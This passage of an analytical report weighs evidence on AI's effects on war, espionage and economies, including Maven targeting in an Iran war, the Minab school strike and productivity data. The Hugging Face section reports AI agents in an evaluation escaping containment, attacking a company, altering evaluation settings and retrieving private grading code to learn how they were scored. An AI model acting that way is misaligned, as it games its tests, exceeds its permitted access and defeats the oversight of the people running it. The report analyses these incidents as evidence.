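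The pace of the bombing is harder to attribute to AI. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, but the rate soon fell. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March and about 13,000 by 6 April, which is roughly 410 a day for the eleven days after the first and 290 a day after that. The software presumably did not slow down, so other things must have set the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting.

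A simple formula shows why faster targeting may do little for the whole campaign. If targeting takes up a share s of the time between deciding to hit something and hitting it, and AI makes targeting k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is one half, even a thousandfold gain in targeting only doubles the overall pace. Nobody has published s for the Iran war, and it probably varied widely. It would be high for a newly spotted mobile launcher, which can escape during minutes of staff work, and low for a concrete bunker that has been on file for ten years.

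Whether the speed brought victory depends partly on how victory is defined. Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) argued in June that the president had met none of his stated goals. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. The opening strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, and his son had replaced him.

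By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the military historian John Arquilla (2026) describes the outcome as one more failure of strategic air power, this time with help from AI.

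The war is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up military work, but not that it gives a country a decisive advantage. It was a hard test of decisive advantage, because bombing alone has seldom forced a government to give in, with or without AI, and a frontier model could be very useful to an army without changing that. The United States was also far stronger than Iran to begin with, so we can learn little from the war about what the same tools would do between two equal powers.

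### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and that about 120 of the dead were children. Iranian state media put the total at 182. Many people immediately suspected that AI was involved in the strike.

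The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the building and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American military with target data, still listed the building as part of the base.

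According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, an American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the site several times, but no one corrected the entry.

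The Pentagon had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged the old intelligence for re-verification, and that staff ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency".

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the error entirely on people. They thought AI would probably not have made it, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But in September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary whose headline goes further than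 those findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

These explanations are compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and Maven then seems to have passed it on. Just Security warns that software can "launder" an old mistake this way, because a target looks more certain when it comes from an advanced system, even if the system only repeated what was in the database.

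The strike could have happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on a target list. AI may have made people more likely to miss a bad entry by giving them more targets to check in a short time.

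Proper checks were still possible at this pace. If one analyst needs half an hour to check a target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts on duty around the clock for a day. Most of the first day's targets were also known well in advance. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a military career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The military had bought software that produced targets faster without making sure it had enough people to check them.

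Claude's role in the strike, if any, is unknown. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic does not know exactly how the military used its models, but that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed". The Next Web points out that he could not know this without knowing how the models were used. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. Even if they are right, that person may not have had time to examine the target before approving it.

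The official record could answer many of these questions, but the Pentagon has kept it secret. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July. A Senate committee voted to limit the defence secretary's travel budget until he complied, according to Amnesty International USA. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, so almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to blame the software and others to protect it.

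Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a reasonable response to an outdated file but a weaker one to staff ignoring warnings, because an AI reviewer would mostly produce more warnings.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, before it had a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

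Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If people do a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That would matter a good deal to an intelligence service, because its skilled hackers are scarce.

Although Claude did much of the work, the hackers got into only a small number of their targets. Claude's reports sometimes listed passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its findings. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

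In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Goodin of Ars Technica reported that several security researchers doubted the more dramatic claims and were sceptical that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Some compared AI to long-standing hacking toolkits, which made attackers more efficient without transforming their capabilities. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account or look for the same intruders in their own networks.

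Anthropic had mixed motives for reporting the campaign, since it was admitting an embarrassing misuse of its product by spies but also publicizing how capable the product was. Its figures could come only from its own records, because nobody else could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do. The existence of the campaign is therefore much better supported than the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. That estimate depends on how one divides the operation into steps, and the steps Claude did may account for much less than 90 percent of the difficulty.

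Chinese state hackers had been breaking into organisations like these for two decades without AI, and the group relied mostly on ordinary, widely available tools. Any one of the intrusions could probably have happened without AI, but attacking 30 organisations with so little human labour would have been much harder. The campaign therefore shows that AI increased the scale of the attacks but did not yet give the attackers a decisive advantage, though the models they used were soon out of date.

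### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. No person had told them to. OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity evaluation, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes, on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

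OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By October, it was monitoring every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Unlike the school strike or the espionage campaign, this incident would not have happened without AI, because no human attacker wanted it. People are still responsible for it, since they chose to test the hacking skills of more than a thousand agents and built the containment that failed. The public record is also better than in the other cases. METR, an outside organisation, examined how the agents behaved and reasoned, and its account was unflattering to OpenAI. But its investigation was short and limited to what OpenAI let it see. More information may come out in the lawsuit.

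Hacking tests had not settled whether AI could break into a real company's network without a person directing it. AI has now done so at least once, although that does not establish how well it would do against defenders who were expecting an attack. The break-in gave nobody a military advantage. It matters more to the concern about controlling AI, because hundreds of agents did something harmful together while trying only to get a better score. Proponents of the trajectory argument had usually placed that danger in the future, but models that already existed produced a small version of it.

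### The case that present dangers are neglected

Some critics think that talk of future weapons has drawn attention away from harm that AI is already helping to cause. They also think it is a mistake to call present models "limited", because a model that isn't powerful can still be dangerous when an army relies on it, and its unreliability may be what makes it dangerous.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker made this case in *Mind the Gap* (2024), before the Iran war. They observed that policy had focused on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. US rules at the time required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that almost no existing model reached. A military could therefore use a smaller model to help choose targets without the rule applying.

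Khlaaf and colleagues argued that AI was already affecting who lived and died through its use in surveillance and targeting. They pointed to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza. None of these was a general-purpose model, but the researchers saw them as a precedent for unreliable predictions that lead to many civilian deaths, and expected commercial models to follow.

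Khlaaf and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that the information about private people in commercial models' huge training sets can also help an army find someone, track them or put them on a list. Withholding a model's weights does not solve this, because attackers can sometimes extract training data just by querying the model. Putting commercial models into military systems also gives an enemy new ways to attack those systems. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may need to separate military AI from commercial models and keep personal data out of commercial training sets.

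*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West, adds a historical comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed to it. The number is debatable, but it gave engineers a limit to meet before they could call a plant safe. Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies have used an arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to avoid setting such limits. The companies have also borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" for much looser kinds of assurance.

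The Iran war supports a good part of this. A commander who tolerates one wrong target in a thousand should expect about 13 wrong targets in a campaign of 13,000. If AI makes a campaign ten times larger, the error rate has to fall tenfold to keep the number of mistakes the same. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, so they do not get them. He also thinks that armies that do not assess the effects of their AI cannot know whether it is making things better or worse. Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate, though a rise in civilian deaths after its introduction would not prove that Maven caused it, because wars also become more or less intense for other reasons.

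Unreliable AI can mislead intelligence officers as well as targeting staff. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that an analyst relied on false claims from an AI model, with nearly disastrous results. The account is second-hand and concerns a secret matter, so it may overstate how close the disaster was. But the mechanism is believable, and it connects present use of AI to the theory of preventive war, in which a false belief about a rival can be as dangerous as a true one.

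The critics' case is weaker where it dismisses future dangers as hypothetical. In 2024, their own examples of commercial models in targeting were mostly contractors' proposals and sales pitches. Khlaaf and colleagues were extrapolating too, and by 2026 Claude's presence in Maven had proved them largely right. It would be odd to accept that forecast and reject every other one on principle. They also had no case of an enemy using personal data from a commercial model to find a target, so that part of their argument is still a prediction. AI-assisted hacking, one of the dangers they treated as hypothetical, has since been observed.

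### Whether both can matter

A government can worry about both an inaccurate targeting system today and a dangerous biological model three years from now. Some measures help with both, such as keeping records of what models do, letting outsiders test them, and training staff to question their answers. Present standards will also shape future use, and rules that are too weak for a model that summarises documents will be far too weak for one that selects targets. According to Albergotti, Palantir expects language models to take on more of the planning, perhaps including strategy or autonomous targeting decisions.

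The two concerns do compete when fear of a rival's future AI becomes a reason to deploy today's AI before it is ready. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy for American dominance, and the next month Maven was used in a major war with an old database. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, warns that the Pentagon has rapidly spent tens of billions of dollars on new technology without enough oversight. Khlaaf and Myers West are most convincing on this point. The sensible response to concern about future AI is to prepare for later models, which does not require deploying an unreliable one now.

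Other analysts accept that AI will transform war but expect it to take much longer than one would guess from the trend charts. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks the largest changes on the battlefield will take decades. He has compared AI with the industrial revolution, which changed armies over generations as they learned to use railways, engines and tanks. On this view, how quickly armed forces can reorganise around AI matters most, and a better model does not speed that up very much.

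Minab illustrates his point fairly well. Commanders had a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 and a database from the 1980s, and the database seems to have mattered more. Maven took nine years to grow from a drone-footage project into a system with 100,000 users. Improving the model in such a system may take an afternoon, but replacing the database, retraining the analysts and deciding who is responsible for mistakes will take years.

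Scharre's forecast of decades fits armies better than hackers. The group that used Claude for espionage needed no new doctrine, procurement programme or legislative approval, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed even less. An attacker can start using a better model on the day it comes out. If military change does take decades, that is reassuring about the battlefield, but the speed at which attackers can adopt new models is still rather alarming for network security.

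## Economic evidence: spending, productivity and adoption

The industrial revolution, to which Scharre compares AI, changed armies partly by changing economies. A rich country can pay for more soldiers and equipment, and productive factories can make weapons quickly once a war begins. Ding and Dafoe (2021) note in *Engines of Power* that Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. They also cite Michael Beckley's research on battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, in which countries with more productive economies tended to field more effective forces. An AI model that isn't used in any weapon could therefore still shift the balance of power by raising a country's output.

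The size of the shift depends on how much AI speeds up growth. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) reports that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect economies to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, while economists who study AI tend to be more cautious. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 15 percent a year and the other at 2 percent. After ten years, the first economy is 3.3 times as large as the second, so the first country can spend 3.3 times as much on defence for the same share of income. If AI instead added one percentage point to the first country's annual growth, its lead after ten years would be only about 10 percent.

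CNAS warns that if America's competitors won a large share of the world's AI market, other countries would come to rely on them, giving those competitors leverage. This could happen even if AI did little for economic growth, as long as customers found it hard to switch suppliers.

### What makes an asset strategic

Governments call many industries strategic without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test:

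strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or military service making the decision. Left to itself, that firm or service will probably invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalisation is the degree to which the cost or benefit stays inside one country. Because the three terms are multiplied together, a very low score on one outweighs high scores on the others. For example, basic medical research is important and private firms underfund it, but it scores low on nationalisation because its benefits easily reach rivals.

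Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. The first arises in industries with high barriers to entry, such as aircraft engines, where Chinese firms still lag behind the leaders despite government support. The second arises when a technology benefits the whole economy in ways its owners cannot charge for, as American railways did in the nineteenth century. The third arises when a country depends on imports that a rival can cut off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, but they came mainly from Chile and the British blockade could stop them.

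All three apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe think the railway comparison matters most. In their view, the policy debate has given too much attention to which countries can cut off others' chip supplies. They also point out that export controls on chipmaking equipment exploit a rival's dependence but cost the exporters revenue that helps them stay ahead.

Their account of America's rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s shows how a large total can mislead. In 1986, the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in "high-tech industries", which included scales and cash registers, and the report led to a series of new councils and commissions. Counting by industry gave a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988, but counting high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had overlooked a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. In November 1988, its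 only producer announced that it was closing, and the government had to negotiate to keep it open.

### What companies and investors expect

The totals for AI are much larger. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion.

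These sums show that companies that see AI up close are willing to risk a great deal on its future. They are weaker evidence that the bet is sound, because a company that stopped building while its rivals continued could lose customers, even if the industry as a whole was building too much.

Revenue is better evidence of present usefulness, since customers are paying for what they can already use. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, though 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is counting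 on much more growth.

Even revenue overstates what customers have gained so far, because some are only experimenting. CNAS also mentions circular financing deals among the main AI companies, which can turn one firm's investment into another's sales.

Investors became less confident in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

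A share price is an estimate of future profit, which can differ greatly from usefulness to a country. If competition drove the price of AI close to its cost, the companies selling it would earn little while their customers gained a great deal. The railway comparison suggests something similar. The fall in shares is therefore poor evidence that AI lacks strategic value, but it could still affect security, because private money pays for American progress. The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. A long loss of investor confidence would make this spending hard to sustain, and the capability trend depends on it.

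### What has happened to output

American workers have not become much more productive yet. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent that quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), which attributed an upward revision partly to investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to measured output whether or not anyone later puts it to good use, so some of this growth is the AI spending boom measured another way.

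National figures can also hide a real gain. If programmers do 2 percent of a country's work by value, and AI lets them produce 30 percent more over three years, national output rises by 0.6 percent in total, or about 0.2 percent a year. That is too small to distinguish from other changes in output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. But developers may have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, so this is better evidence about activity than about value.

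MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

The formula used earlier for targeting in the Iran war gives a rough estimate of how much of the work of producing a release was coding. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding's share must have been about 36 percent. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56 percent, unless AI also took over some of the other work. The 2.8 figure, a 180 percent increase, is the top of a range, so coding's true share may be larger.

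### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether AI can take over whole jobs. It measures how often AI agents do at least as well as a human professional on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

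The index measures AI agents' ability, not their adoption, but it can help indicate when hiring one begins to make sense. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $120 including the time to check it, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails. Trying the AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 24 percent of the time. The average project costs $608 at a 2.5 percent success rate and $515 at 21 percent, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. At 41.3 percent, the average cost falls to $414.

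The prices are invented, but the pattern is probably common. A model can improve a lot without affecting the economy, until one more improvement makes it worth using for a whole class of work. The productivity figure covers July to September, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it cannot show what happens at 41 percent.

### Why the measures diverge

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Multiple |
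|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion (2025) | up to $740 billion (2026 plans) | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 12 |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 17 |
| American output per hour, with 2025 set at 100 | 100 (third quarter of 2025) | 102.1 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.02 |

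Part of the contrast arises because Anthropic's revenue and the index scores started low, while output per hour covers nearly all private business, including haircuts and trucking. More of it comes from timing, since companies pay for a data centre before anyone uses it, and their customers pay for AI before they have reorganised their work to get the most out of it.

The gap could also mean that the spending is a mistake. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists later attributed much of this to the long delay between a technology's arrival and its full effect, but a useless technology would look the same in its early years. The studies of programmers offer a way to distinguish a delay from a mistake. If releases and downloads start to catch up with coding activity, the delay is ending. If they stay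 flat for several more years while models keep improving, the investors were probably wrong about how much the code was worth.

### The case that adoption decides power

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country overtakes its rivals when it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as steam engines, electricity or computers, through its economy faster than they do. He also argues that scholars have paid too much attention to where inventions come from. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, comes to be used in many industries, and pays off most when other technologies and ways of working adapt to it.

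A new technology can take decades to raise productivity. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Older factories ran every machine from one central steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout.

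Armed forces were no quicker to adopt new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, an admiral who did as much as anyone to electrify the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

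Russia is Ding and Dafoe's main example of a country that had an invention but could not spread its use. Its forces pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, they lacked the equipment and trained people to encrypt their messages, so the Germans had access to their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. But Russia's submarines were as good as the best foreign ones, and Ding and Dafoe conclude that the problem came from a weak electrical industry rather than general backwardness. The comparison gives this conclusion some support, but it covers only two technologies, and Russia's submarines depended on German engines.

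If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its full military effect could take until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that such delays may be getting shorter.

The best-known general statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and deciding to adopt them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect transformative effects to take decades.

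Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, unlike the Brookings case for looser chip controls. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cautioned that readers who had moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view more plainly that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a way to make them faster.

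Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should subtract the damage from accidents and misuse when they compare their gains from AI. A country that adopted AI later but managed the risks better could then overtake an early leader. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

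This case accepts that capability is rising quickly. It mainly challenges premise 4 of the trajectory argument, that a rival's lead may be hard to reverse, because a lead in models is worth little to a country that cannot use them widely. It also strengthens premise 3, because if training engineers and reorganising armed forces takes decades, a government that wants the benefits in the 2040s should start now.

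### How far the comparison with electricity holds

An office can start using a new AI model in minutes, without buying motors or moving its machines. Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth is consistent with this, as is the Deloitte survey, in which almost a quarter of companies reported at least moderate use of AI agents. But full adoption takes more than access. With access to AI, the programmers produced much more code but few extra releases.

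AI also needs more heavy equipment than most software. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were already limiting growth.

A better reason to doubt the comparison is that AI might do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a model that writes code might learn to review it, test it and connect it to a company's old databases. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they need not continue to do so. The jump in the Remote Labor Index gives this some support. But Epoch AI found that no model could do its staff's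 work to the standard it expects of an employee, which counts against the idea, at least for 2026.

A shorter delay would be enough to cause trouble. If AI takes half as long as electricity did, its main military effects will arrive in the early 2030s instead of the 2050s. That would be before many of the submarines and warheads now on order enter service, or soon after.

### Effects that need few users

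Ding's argument is about the power of whole countries, but a single competent group can carry out a network intrusion. The espionage campaign of 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face happened without any visible change in productivity, and a hundred more like them might not change it either, so economic data are the wrong evidence for judging this danger.

Unreliability is also less of a problem for attackers than for employers. An employer has to check every piece of work and pay again when it fails, but a hacker can often ignore the failures. If an attack succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, a hacker who tries it on 100 targets has a 92 percent chance of getting into at least one. That assumes the attempts are independent and cheap, and that early failures do not alert the other targets.

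Defence, however, does depend on diffusion, because every hospital and power company has to repair its own systems. Slow adoption therefore makes this threat worse. Kapoor and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their own premises. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their disagreement with people who fear the trajectory is much smaller here than over superintelligence.

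AI research is also concentrated among few users. If models sped up work at a handful of laboratories, capability could rise much faster before the rest of the economy had adapted to existing models. METR's estimate that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this has begun.

Models do less well on tests of original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Kapoor and colleagues, who had AI agents write papers that expert reviewers then rejected, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. These findings are consistent with METR's if models do much of the engineering and people still supply most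 of the ideas.

Faster research would also remove only part of the delay before an army can use a new AI method widely. If a method takes four years to invent and another sixteen to spread through the army, doubling the speed of research shortens the total from twenty years to eighteen. To save much more than that, AI would have to shorten the sixteen years as well, and the studies of programmers provide little evidence of that so far.

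## Surveys, forecasts and crisis exercises

Governments ask experts what to expect from better AI models and have officials rehearse decisions in simulated crises, because trend charts and productivity figures are not enough to determine how soon those models will change what an army or a spy agency can do.

### What practitioners expect

From 30 April to 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87 percent of them had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence officials and former White House staff.

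Sixty-three percent of respondents expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, and 80 percent by 2035. IST defined these as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The typical respondent expected superintelligence about five years later, though twenty thought AI would never reach it.

IST also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, but a quarter of respondents said 15 percent or less and another quarter said 75 percent or more. Answers clustered towards the two ends, so the median may represent a moderate view that few people hold.

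The wording probably explains some of this spread, because an agent is operating outside human control whether it escapes from a test for an afternoon or seizes a power grid. Respondents were much less worried about the worst outcomes. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many must therefore expect failures of control that fall well short of catastrophe. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which on a loose reading of the question was already a case of AI operating outside human control.

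IST most emphasized its comparison between the risk of catastrophe respondents expected and the risk they thought society should accept. In its foreword, IST says that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their own limit. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, and about 34 of those 56 (61 percent) put the risk at or above their limit. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates might have been slightly below their limits. That leaves about 25 respondents who clearly put the risk above their limit.

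### Present uses and slow institutions

Almost all respondents thought AI was already useful to the armed forces or soon would be, and only 2 percent saw no significant military opportunity. Seventy-three percent chose cyber defence and network resilience as a leading opportunity, and 61 percent chose intelligence analysis, where a model can process far more material than a person can.

Many respondents nevertheless described the models of mid-2026 as unreliable. They wanted experts to check the output, and one complained that companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national-security work. When IST asked about threats, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Their greatest worry about military use was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control.

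These answers suggest that practitioners want to use existing models for work that people can check, but fear what more capable models will do in an enemy's hands or without supervision. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the frontier companies are trying to build.

Respondents saw the main obstacles in their own institutions. Fifty-nine percent named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, ahead of laws and regulations (48 percent) and coordination with companies (38 percent). "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others blamed slow procurement, a shortage of technical staff, and military data scattered across systems that cannot exchange it. Several said the government could not test frontier models itself and had to rely on the sellers'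 claims about their capabilities.

This is the most valuable part of the survey, because someone who has spent ten years in the Pentagon has seen how slowly it buys software but has no such experience to draw on about when AGI will arrive. The testimony supports premise 3 of the trajectory argument, that defences and policies take years to put in place, and Ding's view that adoption matters more than invention. One respondent expected the military that learned fastest to beat one with slightly better AI.

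### What 111 answers can bear

IST sent 350 invitations, mostly through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 for a completed questionnaire. It did not try to draw a representative sample. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 percent listed technology or technology policy among their main fields. Skeptics outside the field, such as military officers who doubt that AI will matter for long, were unlikely to receive the survey and had little reason to spend 40 minutes on it.

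The people who declined could easily have changed the headline figures. If they were half as likely as the respondents to expect AGI by 2032, the share among everyone invited would have been about 42 percent, compared with 63 percent among respondents. Nobody knows what they thought. The survey also covered only people based in the United States, so it cannot show what officials in Beijing or London expect.

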